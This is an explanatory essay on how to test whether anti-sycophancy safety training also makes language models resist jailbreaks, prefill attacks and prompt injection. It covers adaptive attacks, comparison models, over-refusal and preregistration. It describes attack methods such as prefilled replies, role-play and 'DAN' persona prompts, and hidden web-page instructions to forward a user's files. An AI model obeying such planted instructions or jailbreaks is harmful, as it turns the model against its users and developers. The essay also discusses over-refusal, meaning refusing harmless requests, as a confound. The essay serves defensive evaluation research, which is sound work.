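# Testing a safety method for security properties it was not designed to provide

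## What a secondary security property is and why it needs its own test

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have many techniques for making a model safer. Most have a single purpose, such as making the model less inclined to flatter users or removing knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. After applying such a technique, researchers sometimes notice that the model has also become harder to attack, although the technique wasn't designed for that. This is a security claim, and testing it requires methods that research on flattery or hazardous knowledge does not otherwise need.

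Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) provide a typical case in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They trained Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, against sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to want or believe. The training pushed the model to process a question in nearly the same way whether or not the user had suggested a wrong answer. Before training, suggesting a wrong answer made the model about 27 percentage points more likely to choose it. After training, the increase was about 4 points.

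They then tested the same model against prefill attacks, which its training had not covered. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, so that the model continues from what looks like an agreement to help. Prefills raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests by 52 percentage points in the original model and by 34 points after the sycophancy training.

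A model that learned only not to defer to its users also resists prefill attacks better, but this does not show that it is hard to jailbreak in general. On ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, the jailbreak success rate fell only from 49% to 47%. The prefill figure is the rate of compliance with the prefill minus the rate without it, so it can fall either because prefills become less effective or because the model complies with more of the bare requests, which leaves less for a prefill to add. All of these results come from a single base model, which Gautam and colleagues list among their limitations.

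### The basic terms

The *primary property* of a safety method is the one its designers built it to improve. For the Gemma model, this is resistance to a user's wrong suggestions. The method may also affect the model's resistance to deliberate attackers, even though its designers did not set out to provide it. This kind of resistance is a *secondary security property*, and the Gemma model's resistance to prefills is an example. If training for the primary property alone improves a secondary security property, the improvement is a *by-product gain*.

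You can't always tell from a paper's title whether a security gain is a by-product. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) cut the jailbreak success rate of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on ClearHarm from 67.8% to 2.9%, using a technique that also reduces sycophancy. But they trained separate models for the two problems, and the jailbreak models learned from 830 to 1,330 examples of jailbreaks. This is a *second use* of the technique, because security was a goal of the training. The result doesn't show how sycophancy training affects jailbreaks.

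A *jailbreak* is an input by which a user gets a model to comply with a request that its developer wants it to refuse. The user typically wraps the harmful request in a framing such as a role-play. In a *prompt injection*, a third party plants text in material the model reads in order to turn the model against its user. For example, a web page might carry hidden instructions to forward the user's private files. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) separates the two by whose intent the attacker defeats, the developer's in a jailbreak and the user's in an injection. The distinction matters for by-products because a model that defers less to its users might plausibly resist jailbreaks, where the pressure comes from the user, but it is much less clear why it would resist instructions planted in a web page.

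A *threat model* states an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. For example, the attacker might be a member of the public who wants instructions for making a poison, knows which safety method the developer used, has only a chat window, and will give up after an evening. Access matters for prefills, where the attacker writes the start of the model's reply. Someone who has downloaded an open model can do this, but a chat window usually doesn't allow it, so better resistance to prefills is worth little to a developer whose users have only the window. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide written when most such research concerned image classifiers, treats the threat model as part of the defence, arguing that without one, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

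The usual measure of the outcome is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of attack goals that count as achieved under a stated counting rule. If an attacker seeks answers to 100 harmful requests and gets 49, the ASR is 49%. The *judge* is the person, rule or model that decides which responses count. Irpan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. To check it, they labelled 80 responses themselves, favouring difficult cases, and agreed with it on 91%.

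Attacks differ in how they relate to the method under test. A *static attack* is one that the evaluator fixes in advance and reuses unchanged, like a published list of jailbreak prompts. A *held-out attack* is of a kind that was not used to train or choose the model. Role-play would qualify if the developers had used only disguised spelling for both. An *adaptive attack* is designed or optimised against the particular method. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, built one by training a small language model to write jailbreaks, rewarding it whenever the target gave harmful help, and repeating the training separately for each defended model. An attack can be both held-out and static, as the prefills in the Gemma experiment were, because the sycophancy training had not involved them and nobody had adapted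 them to that training.

### Average case and worst case

Why not just run a good benchmark? Because a benchmark usually estimates an average, and an attacker has no interest in the average. The two quantities look like this:

$$\text{average case: } \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f(x))\big] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x' \in A(x)} L(f(x'))\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a request from some collection, $f(x)$ is the model's response, and $L$ is 1 if the response gives harmful help and 0 if it doesn't. The set $A(x)$ contains every version of the request that the threat model allows the attacker to try. Carlini and colleagues write the second expression for image classifiers, where $A(x)$ contains every image within a small distance of the original. For a language model, it contains every rewording and framing of the request, and nobody can list them all.

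An evaluator can estimate the first quantity by running a few hundred requests and taking the mean. The second is a maximum, which the evaluator has to search for, and a search that finds nothing could mean either that the model is secure or that the search was weak. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. The best available evidence is that people tried hard to find one and failed.

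Sampling can also miss a rare failure altogether. Their example is a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, so the system would almost always look identical to one that never fails. Someone who understands the system and looks for the failure is far more likely to find it.

A method can lower the average attack success rate without improving the worst case. Suppose there are 100 ways to phrase a harmful request, and a model complies with ten of them before some training and one afterward. The average success rate has dropped from 10% to 1%, but an attacker who can try all 100 phrasings still succeeds. The training does help against an attacker who picks five phrasings at random and then gets locked out, whose chance of success falls from about 42% to 5%. Whether the gain counts as security depends on which of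 these attackers the threat model describes.

*Jailbroken* (2023), an early study of why safety training fails, shows how a narrow set of attacks can mislead an evaluator. Every role-play attack it tested failed against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, including prompts that worked on OpenAI's GPT-4. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude would have scored perfectly on a benchmark made up only of role-play prompts, yet the study concluded that such targeted training is insufficient. Simple attacks that each worked on only a fraction of requests were extremely effective in combination, and an evaluator who ran each attack alone would miss this. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve later defences with adaptive attacks.

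Averages are still a reasonable way to measure sycophancy, the primary property. Most users who mention a wrong answer are not searching for wording that will fool the model, so a sample of ordinary questions represents them reasonably well. Averages become a problem when researchers also use them to measure the security property.

### Why test a by-product at all

The practical reason to test a secondary security property separately is that people may come to rely on it. Gautam and colleagues hope that consistency training, their family of methods, can mitigate other threats without explicit training datasets. A developer who mistakes that hope for an established result might skip a dedicated defence against prefills and then depend on a property that nobody had tested with serious attacks.

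By-products can also reveal how a method works. Gautam and colleagues suggest that sycophancy and some attacks share a structure, in which a confident but misleading context pushes the model to follow the wrong directive, and that training teaches the model to resist. This explanation is a guess, but it can be tested. If the benefit comes from resisting pressure, it should appear mainly when the context applies pressure.

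Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, ran roughly this check on three of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. They fine-tuned each model on sycophantic answers, with and without an intervention that limits how much sycophancy the model picks up. In the largest model, the intervention left sycophancy 53.5 percentage points lower than ordinary fine-tuning did, but refusal of plain harmful requests only 1.7 points higher. In the smallest, sycophancy was 43 points lower, but refusal was also 7.1 points lower. When they added a short suffix to the same requests that used praise or disappointment to urge compliance, refusal in the largest model was 26.4 points higher with the intervention than without it.

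This fits the pressure explanation fairly well, but it is weaker evidence of a by-product gain than it appears, because the comparison is with a model that had lost much of its refusal under pressure by learning to be sycophantic. In the largest model, the intervention restored about 95% of that loss, so it still refused slightly less than the model without fine-tuning. Only the smallest model refused more under pressure than it had at the start.

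The third reason for testing is that a method may make security worse without anyone noticing. Gautam and colleagues also trained Gemma to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. Its frustration score, on a scale of 0 to 10, fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but the jailbreak success rate rose from 49% to 87%. They explain that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is appropriate with an impatient user but not with a dangerous request. A routine capability check would not have revealed the problem, since the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, moved only from 0.786 to 0.775. A prefill test alone would have wrongly suggested that security had improved, because the prefill effect fell from 52 points to 40. The same line of work includes other unintended interactions between a defence against one risk and a model's exposure to another. *Consistency Training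 while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that consistency training can worsen misalignment already present in a model.

### Why be suspicious of one

A purpose-built defence comes with an argument for why attacks should fail, which critics can test. A by-product gain usually has no such argument. Researchers see the attack success rate (ASR) fall and look for the reason afterwards, and the reason may have little to do with the method. When Wang and colleagues replaced their sycophancy feature with random ones, the random versions could match the gains in direct refusal. A lower ASR may also come from *over-refusal*, since a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. An over-refusing model turns down harmless requests as well, often because they resemble harmful ones.

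People who report a security benefit as a by-product tend to specialise in something other than security. A team that studies sycophancy, for example, may have little practice at attacking its own defence. Doing this well takes skill, and even people who practise it make mistakes. Carlini and colleagues observed in 2019 that others quickly showed most proposed defences against adversarial inputs to be incorrect.

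Such teams understandably use whichever security benchmark is at hand, and that choice can determine the result. Wang and colleagues would have found almost no benefit in their largest model if they had tested only the plain requests, and a large benefit if they had tested only the pressured ones. Nasr and colleagues also point out that the prompts in static collections worked against some earlier model when they were published, and a new model may resist them for reasons unrelated to the method being tested.

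A sound evaluation therefore starts by stating the claim precisely, before anyone runs an attack. The evaluator then chooses the models to compare and the attacks to include, adapts the attacks to the method, decides when to stop, and scores the responses. If a gain remains, it is worth finding out what causes it, what its limits are, and what got worse before deciding how strong a claim the result supports.

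## Stating the claim before running any attack

A team that has trained a model against sycophancy might announce that the model is now "harder to jailbreak". Nobody can test that as it stands, because almost any improvement on any attack would fit it. A version that could turn out to be false looks more like this:

> Training Gemma-3-27B to disregard users' wrong suggestions, with no harmful requests in the training data, lowers the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm by at least 10 percentage points. The baseline is the same model trained for just as long on the same questions without the suggestions. The attacker knows about the training, can write only user messages and gets 50 attempts per request. The gain comes from resistance to pressure, so it should be larger when the attacker applies pressure than when the attacker makes the request plainly.

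The 10 points and the 50 attempts are illustrations, but the team has to choose numbers like these. The drop from 49% to 47% that Gautam and colleagues measured on ClearHarm would count as "harder to jailbreak" but would fail the claim above. According to *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for companies that run trials, some vaccine trials have to demonstrate an effect of a minimum size. The statistical test can then check whether the effect exceeds that size rather than zero. A developer deciding whether to drop another defence needs the same kind of threshold.

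The number of attempts matters for a similar reason. A model might pass the test with one attempt per request and fail it with 50, and both results would be correct.

The sentence about mechanism is easy to leave out, but it provides another way to show that the claim is wrong. If jailbreak success fell equally for pressured and plain requests, the team would still have reduced jailbreaks, but a general increase in refusals would explain the drop better than resistance to pressure.

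The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) covers which claim about a model a test is meant to support, and whether the developers fixed their intended claims in advance or fitted explanations to the results.

### Auditing the training data

The team can call the gain a by-product only if the phrase "with no harmful requests in the training data" is true, so someone has to read the data first. If the data include attacks, or refusals of harmful requests, the team has also used the technique to train for security, and a lower attack success rate shows only that security training improves security.

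Harmful requests are the obvious thing to look for, and a general-purpose chat dataset can contain some, along with refusals, even if nobody added them for security. Refusals matter even when the request is harmless, because a model that learns to decline requests for a password may become more likely to decline requests in general. Jailbreak text can also appear without a harmful request, for example when a role-play framing surrounds an innocent question and the model learns to ignore the framing.

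Shared templates are harder to spot, because test attacks can use new text but keep the layout of the training examples. In *Instructional Segment Embedding*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much this can matter. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-13B on examples that taught it to ignore instructions planted in the material it was processing. In the simplest test attack, the planted instruction came at the end of the material, and the model resisted it every time. When they placed the instruction at both the beginning and the end, resistance fell to 64.9%. A model fine-tuned without any attack examples resisted the same attack 62.0% of the time, so training on attacks gave almost no extra protection once the layout changed. It still helped when the planted text also told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. With the changed layout, the trained model resisted that attack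 98.6% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the other model.

A paper can report in one sentence which of its test attacks were also used in training. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, tested their models on four fixed injection attacks and stated that the training had included two of them, so a reader can treat the other two as held-out.

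A keyword search will find exact copies of known jailbreaks but miss paraphrases, so an auditor should also read a random sample of the data and, if a language model wrote the examples, the instructions it received. The auditor should also check the data the team used to choose between versions of the model. If the team kept whichever version did best on a jailbreak test, it selected for security, even if the training data were clean. If the audit finds a problem, the team can remove the offending examples and train again. If the security gain survives, the team has much better grounds for calling it a by-product.

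### How the claim changed in instruction-hierarchy training

A chat model receives text from the developer's system message, the user's messages, and the output of tools such as web search. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches the model which source takes priority when their instructions conflict. Research on this method shows how a security claim can change while the method's name stays the same.

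*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the training at OpenAI, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now long out of date. The researchers trained the model to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as though it had never seen any that conflicted. For example, if the developer has told the model to list the verbs in a text, it should list them even if the text contains orders addressed to the model.

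This training targeted prompt injection from the start, so resistance to it was part of the primary property. Jailbreak resistance was a secondary property. Wallace and colleagues left jailbreak data out to see whether the training would generalise, and they reported that jailbreak robustness rose by more than 30% over a comparison model with similar fine-tuning, but only on general-capabilities data. They interpreted this as a sign that the model had internalised the hierarchy.

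An audit mostly supports calling this a by-product gain, but the training data may have included a little jailbreak text paired with refusals. The data included refusals of requests to reveal the system message and of instructions that left the model no way to proceed. Wallace's team gives an example of the second kind, in which a user tells the model that it is now "DAN", a persona from a well-known family of jailbreak prompts. Outsiders can't check how much of this text the data contained, because company restrictions prevented Wallace's team from sharing it when Wu and colleagues asked.

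The explanation is more doubtful than the gain. In the jailbreak tests, Wallace and colleagues put the jailbreak text in the system message, which has the highest priority. Learning to favour higher-ranked instructions would not by itself make a model resist the text there. Perhaps the model had learned to treat anything that looked like an attack with suspicion, which would fit their finding that it did worse than the comparison model on harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. The study supports the claim that the training made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse more harmful requests when they came with known jailbreak prompts, but it doesn't establish that respect for the hierarchy was the cause.

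Wu and colleagues changed the model itself. A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. They added a second embedding that depends only on where the token came from:

$$e_m = E^{\text{Tok}}[x_m] + E^{\text{Seg}}[h_m]$$

Here $x_m$ is the token at position $m$, and $h_m$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether the token belongs to the system message, the user's message, outside data or the model's own output. The model learns both embedding tables, $E^{\text{Tok}}$ and $E^{\text{Seg}}$, in training. Wu and colleagues trained models on the same data with and without the segment embedding, so they could attribute a difference to it more confidently than if the data had changed too.

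They also kept harmful requests out of the training data. For the test, they joined each of 313 harmful requests to a jailbreak prompt drawn at random from public collections. With one training set, the embedding improved resistance to one of these collections in all six categories of harm, by up to 18%. With another training set, it made little or no difference.

Wu and colleagues then tried adaptive jailbreaks on 50 requests. Without the embedding, the models resisted 0% to 2% of the time, depending on the training set, and with it 2% to 4%. A single request accounts for 2 percentage points. They wrote that they did not expect the method to help here, because none of their data taught the model to reject jailbreaks and because an attacker can aim the adversarial text at the model directly. Their by-product claim therefore covers someone who copies a jailbreak prompt from a website, but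 not someone who keeps working on the model until a jailbreak succeeds.

The results for prompt injection were different. Against injections that another language model repeatedly refined, the embedding raised resistance from 39.9% to 57.2% with one of the training sets. Kariyappa and Suh later gave three models the same kind of embedding and trained each in two ways. Fixed injection attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time, while an attack optimised using the model's internals succeeded between 4% and 48% of the time, depending on the model and the training. Anyone who reports a figure for this method therefore has to say which property was tested and against which attacker.

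Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) made resistance to attack an explicit goal of training in *IH-Challenge*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks such as keeping a PIN secret or producing only valid JSON, a structured data format. During training, a second model wrote messages to make GPT-5-Mini break these rules, tried them on the current version and revised them. GPT-5-Mini received a reward when a short program confirmed that it had kept to the rule. Average robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% over 16 benchmarks, which included both tasks like those in the training and unfamiliar ones. Guo and colleagues note that two of the outside test sets, both involving secret passwords, resemble the training tasks.

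The same study reports that unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, a result that is harder to classify. Guo and colleagues excluded jailbreak tasks from training because a program can't grade them objectively, and they call the improvements in safety and prompt-injection robustness a "side-effect". In that sense, they didn't train for these improvements directly. But the model was attacked during training, so the result is best described as a transfer from one security property to others. It can't support the claim that a method with no attacks in its training data would have the same effect.

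The safety figure also depends on a safety policy in the system message. A harmful request conflicts with this higher-ranked policy, so the hierarchy is a plausible explanation for the result, which it wasn't for the 2024 jailbreak tests. A developer who leaves the policy out shouldn't count on the 0.7%.

The strongest attacks in the study tested the models on the kinds of task used in training, not on harmful requests. Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts, and the success rate fell from 36.2% to 11.7%. The evidence on harmful requests comes from a fixed set of difficult conversations, so we can infer much less from it about a determined attacker.

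Some later work aims at security from the start. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and presents it from the introduction onward as a defense against prompt injection. Fewer successful injections would therefore be the intended result rather than a side benefit.

### Choosing the tests in advance

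Guo and colleagues reported prompt injection results on two benchmarks. Robustness rose from 44% to 100% on an internal OpenAI set and from 88% to 91% on the public CyberSecEval 2. A team that published only the first result could make the improvement look much larger without fabricating any data.

Medicine has had to deal with this problem for a long time, since a trial can measure a drug's effect on many outcomes and one of them may improve by luck. The FDA guidance sorts these outcomes, which it calls endpoints, into a hierarchy:

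- *Primary endpoints* establish whether the drug works. In a trial of a heart drug, this might be the number of hospital stays for heart failure.
- *Secondary endpoints* can show further benefits, such as longer survival. Researchers test them formally once they have shown an effect on the primary endpoint.
- *Exploratory endpoints* include everything else. They can suggest new hypotheses, but researchers generally don't use them to support conclusions.

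The FDA wants companies to specify all primary and secondary endpoints, and the analyses they will run on them, before they look at the results. For a method meant to reduce sycophancy, the primary endpoint would be sycophancy, and the secondary endpoints would be one or two named security properties. It makes sense to check sycophancy first, because if the training didn't reduce it, a lower jailbreak rate can't be a by-product of reduced sycophancy, and the team should look for another cause.

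The reason for keeping the list short is arithmetic. Suppose a method has no effect on security, and a team runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a difference that isn't there. The chance of at least one false positive is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. That counts false losses as well as false gains. A team interested only in gains has a 2.5% chance of a false one in each test, which comes to about 40% over 20 tests. Twenty is not many. Two models, five attacks and two judges already make 20 combinations. In practice these tests overlap, because they reuse the same models and requests, and the FDA notes that correlated endpoints may inflate the error less. The tests that a team ran and never mentioned count towards the total as well.

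One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each result would have to be significant at the 0.25% level, which would keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%. The correction makes real but modest gains harder to detect. Naming a single main security test in advance removes the need for it.

The wording of the claim also affects how easily it can pass by chance. The claim "harder to attack in at least one of these five ways" has five chances to pass by luck. Changing it to "harder to attack in all five ways" removes the extra chances, because a single failure refutes the claim, and comes closer to what a defender needs. But it also makes real effects easier to miss. In the FDA's example, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting each of two independent effects has only a 64% chance of detecting both.

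Researchers evaluating language models have further choices to settle. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for registering a plan before the experiment. Researchers who use it commit to a judge model, including its version and instructions, and to a rule for handling malformed or refused responses. They also disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts they tried, because these experiments cost so little that a researcher could try fifteen versions of a prompt and report only one.

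*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The study had its own registered plan and found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect on safety.

Researchers may not follow a plan they registered, but registering it makes departures visible. The plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of medically important information that models leave out, excluded pilot data from the main analysis, but 540 of the 785 scores from one form of evaluation came from a pilot. Readers can see this because the paper sets out the planned and actual analyses side by side.

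### What to do with surprises

Exploratory testing finds by-products that a fixed plan would miss, because nobody can list in advance what they haven't thought of. A plan confined to the expected benefits of a calmer Gemma, for instance, could easily have left out the test that revealed its new weakness to jailbreaks. *Reproducibility* (2025), which argues that AI research should adopt preregistration, cites evidence that preregistration can also add stress and lengthen projects, although the researchers who reported this recommended it overall.

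A team can still run whatever extra tests it likes, provided it labels them as exploratory and treats a surprising result as a hypothesis to confirm on fresh data. Suppose one attack out of 20 became less effective and nobody had predicted it. The team writes down that one prediction and tests it again at the 5% level. If the first result was due to chance, the second test has at most a 5% chance of producing another false positive. Repeating a drug trial can take years, whereas repeating a jailbreak test may take an afternoon, so AI researchers have less excuse to skip this step.

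Confirming a surprising result requires fresh data, because rerunning the same requests mostly shows that the model behaves consistently. The team needs new requests and new examples of the attack, and preferably a second model trained from a different random starting point, in case the result was specific to one training run. It helps to set some requests aside at the start and not use them until there is a result to confirm.

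If the jailbreak rate unexpectedly jumps after calmness training, the developer should hold the model back while someone repeats the test, because a short delay does little harm compared with releasing a model that complies with most harmful requests. If the training unexpectedly improves security, it is safer to keep the existing defences until the test has been repeated.

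## Choosing the models to compare

An evaluator can't tell from an attack success rate alone whether a safety method had any effect. If a model trained to reduce sycophancy complies with 40% of jailbreaks, the evaluator still needs to know how often it would have complied without the training, and which part of the training caused any difference. Answering both questions usually takes more than one comparison model.

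### What each comparison rules out

The first model to test is the one the team started from, so that the method isn't credited with resistance the model already had. This comparison can't establish much else, because fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, and extra training of almost any kind may shift how often it refuses.

A matched control gets the same number of training steps on data of similar length and format, but without the ingredient that defines the method. If it resists jailbreaks as well as the model trained with the method, the gain came from fine-tuning in general. Gautam and colleagues used such a control in one part of their study, fine-tuning a small Gemma model on ordinary instructions to check that the internal changes they had found were specific to consistency training. For jailbreaks and prefills, however, they compared the trained models only with the original,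 so some of the improvement on prefills could be an effect of fine-tuning in general.

When a method has several parts, the team can also remove one at a time, as Wu and colleagues did with the segment embedding. This comparison rules out the possibility that the gain comes from the parts the method shares with more ordinary training.

A developer will also want to know how much security they could get by spending the same amount on training designed for it. For sycophancy training, the natural comparison is a model briefly fine-tuned on refusals of jailbreaks. If that model does far better, the security gained from sycophancy training may be real and still not matter to anyone choosing a defence.

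This dedicated defence also serves as a check on the test. Gautam's team also trained Gemma-3-27B directly against jailbreaks, and the attack success rate on ClearHarm was 51%, compared with 49% for the original model. The 47% they measured after sycophancy training is therefore hard to interpret. Sycophancy training may not help against jailbreaks, or something about the set-up may have kept any training from helping. Irpan and colleagues used the same type of jailbreak training on the same base model and cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%, so the data, the attacks or the training procedure must have differed in some way that mattered.

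The last precaution is to train each model more than once. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, which a number called the seed determines. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models that refuse at different rates, and testing more requests doesn't remove this variation. Suppose the ASR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the team tests one run on 1,000 requests with a success rate near 50%. The sampling error is about 1.6 points, so the total standard error is

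$$\sqrt{5^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 5.2 \text{ points}$$

It would still be 5.0 with 10,000 requests, but it would fall to about 2.3 with five training runs, each tested on its own 1,000 requests.

### Consistency training as a jailbreak defence

Irpan's team compared several ways of training the same model, so their study is a good example of what we can learn from comparison models. Each pair of prompts in the study had a clean version, which makes a request plainly, and a wrapped version, which adds something the model should ignore, such as a user's wrong suggestion or a jailbreak. The team tried two ways of training the model to treat the wrapped prompt like the clean one.

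*Bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT) works on the text of the response. The model answers the clean prompt, and training then makes that answer more likely for the wrapped prompt. For a jailbreak, the answer is the model's refusal of the plain request.

*Activation consistency training* (ACT) works on activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes each token. It penalises the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts:

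$$\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,l}\Big[\big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(p_{\text{wrapped}}) - h_{\theta_{\text{init}},t,l}(p_{\text{clean}}) \big\|^2\Big]$$

Here $h$ is the activation at token position $t$ and layer $l$, $\theta$ is the weights being trained, and $\theta_{\text{init}}$ is the original weights, so the second term is a fixed target. The average covers only the tokens that both prompts end with, because training on every position was unstable. Before building ACT, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into a run on the wrapped prompt. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%.

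For the jailbreak models, they took harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and wrapped them in role-plays, extra text or long lists of harmless requests. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and complied with the wrapped one. Every target in the BCT data was therefore a refusal of a jailbreak, so this is a second use. The tests contained 1,068 prompts from ClearHarm and 2,040 from WildGuardTest, a set of jailbreak attempts labelled by people. The tests were only partly held out, because they included jailbreak types from the training as well as new ones.

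Irpan and colleagues compared two other models besides the untrained one. One was trained on refusals written by an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the model's own refusal more likely and its harmful answer to the jailbreak less likely. To measure over-refusal, they used harmless requests that look harmful, 86 from XSTest and 105 from WildJailbreak. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were as follows, with each average giving equal weight to its two sets.

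| Training | ClearHarm ASR | WildGuardTest ASR | Average ASR | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Older model's refusals | 11.2% | 13.9% | 12.6% | 85.1% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 73.8% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 5.7% | 75.5% |

Consistency training is supposed to work by having the model supply its own targets. The model trained on the older refusals is the closest comparison here to BCT without that feature. It still lost most of its vulnerability, and it answered more benign requests than the BCT model did. On Gemma 3 4B, training on the older refusals lowered the ClearHarm rate to 3.9%, compared with 33.7% for BCT, although the model also refused more harmless requests. Most of the gain seems to come from training on refusals of jailbreaks, whichever model wrote them.

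Training on outdated answers did more damage in the sycophancy experiment. Flash's MMLU score fell from 90.3% to 66.4% when Irpan and colleagues trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, whereas after BCT it was 89.1%. They suggest that Gemini 2.0 Flash may not have been outdated enough for its answers to do similar damage in the jailbreak experiment.

The choice of base model matters too, because testing a method on only one model can give the wrong impression of how well it works on another. ACT looks like a weak defence on Flash, but on Gemma 2 27B it reduced the ClearHarm rate from 71.3% to 13.5%, and the model answered slightly more benign requests than before.

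BCT and ACT also affect models in different ways, not just to different degrees. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, while ACT barely reduced the quantity that BCT minimises. Using both on Flash gave an average ASR of 6.6% and a benign answer rate of 75.7%, about the same as BCT alone. In a blog post on the study, Irpan, Turner and colleagues recommend BCT overall because it simplifies the training pipeline.

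### Comparing models at equal over-refusal

On Flash, the BCT model had a far lower ASR than the ACT model, but it also refused about a quarter of the benign requests. The evaluator should therefore plot each model's ASR against the share of benign requests it answers. One model is clearly better than another only if it does better on one of these measures and no worse on the other.

How much of BCT's gain could be over-refusal? Imagine that the untrained Flash simply refused a random share of everything it now answers, until its benign rate had dropped from 93.8% to BCT's 75.5%. Its ASR would drop in proportion:

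$$57.5\% \times \frac{75.5}{93.8} \approx 46\%$$

BCT reached 5.7%, so it had taught the model to tell jailbreaks from harmless requests much better than chance. A method that scored near 46% would have taught the model only to refuse more often.

To compare two methods fairly, the team holds over-refusal fixed. It first decides what share of benign requests a model must answer, say 85%. It then trains models with each method at several strengths and uses validation data to find those that meet the requirement. For each method, it keeps the qualifying model with the lowest attack success rate (ASR) and tests it on new requests, both harmful and harmless.

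Irpan and colleagues had the material for this, because they trained each method at several learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model. However, they chose their final models by the harmonic mean of the two goals:

$$F = \frac{2sh}{s+h}$$

where $s$ is the share of attacks resisted and $h$ the share of benign requests answered. This favours a balance, but it lets each method settle at a different level of over-refusal. They acknowledge that some BCT settings gave milder safety gains with less loss of helpfulness. Applying the formula to the averages in the table gives 84% for BCT and 86% for the older model's refusals, so the plainer method does slightly better by the very criterion used to select the models. The difference is small enough to be noise.

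An evaluator who has only one version of each model and can't train more can still estimate a comparison by splitting requests randomly between two of them. If 30% of requests went to the BCT model and the rest to the untrained Flash, the pair would answer 88.3% of benign requests, the same as ACT, and its ASR would be about 42%, compared with 38.1% for ACT. At this level of over-refusal, ACT does slightly better than the mixture, although a BCT model trained more gently might beat both. The mixture is useful only for comparison and would be unsafe to deploy, because an attacker could resubmit a request until it reached the untrained model.

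All of this depends on the benign rate, which is the less reliable of the two measurements. The two benign sets have 86 and 105 prompts, so one response changes the result on its set by about one point. The 95% interval for the average benign rate is 66.5% to 83.8% for BCT and 81.8% to 94.2% for ACT, while the intervals for the ASR are at most 5 points wide. Measuring a benign rate of 85% to within 3 points takes roughly 540 prompts. The published intervals also cover only the best run of each method and reflect only the choice of test prompts. They would be wider if they included variation between training runs.

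The benign score also counted only whether the model refused, so a useless answer scored as well as a helpful one. This may favour ACT. Irpan and colleagues noticed that the ACT model more often dodged harmful requests by playing along with the role-play without giving any useful information. If it sometimes did the same with harmless requests, the benign score would not show it. Every benign prompt was also chosen because it looked harmful, so ordinary users would meet fewer refusals than these figures suggest. Irpan's team did not try to reduce over-refusal, but they expect that adding harmless prompts that look harmful to the training data would help. A team that does this should also add them to the training data for its comparison models.

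### The missing test of sycophancy-trained models

Irpan and colleagues' study does not report, in its main text or appendices, how the sycophancy-trained models responded to jailbreaks. If jailbreaks succeeded less often against these models than against matched controls, learning to disregard a user's opinion would also have made the models more resistant to attacks. If jailbreaks succeeded just as often, consistency training could still treat both sycophancy and jailbreaks, but a developer would need to apply it to each separately.

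Gemini 2.5 Flash would be a poor choice for this test. It already avoided the user's wrong answer 86.0% of the time, and BCT raised this only to 89.2%. If its jailbreak rate didn't change, this could be because the training had hardly changed the model. Gemma 3 27B would be better, since BCT raised its figure from 67.8% to 79.5% and ACT raised it to 80.1%.

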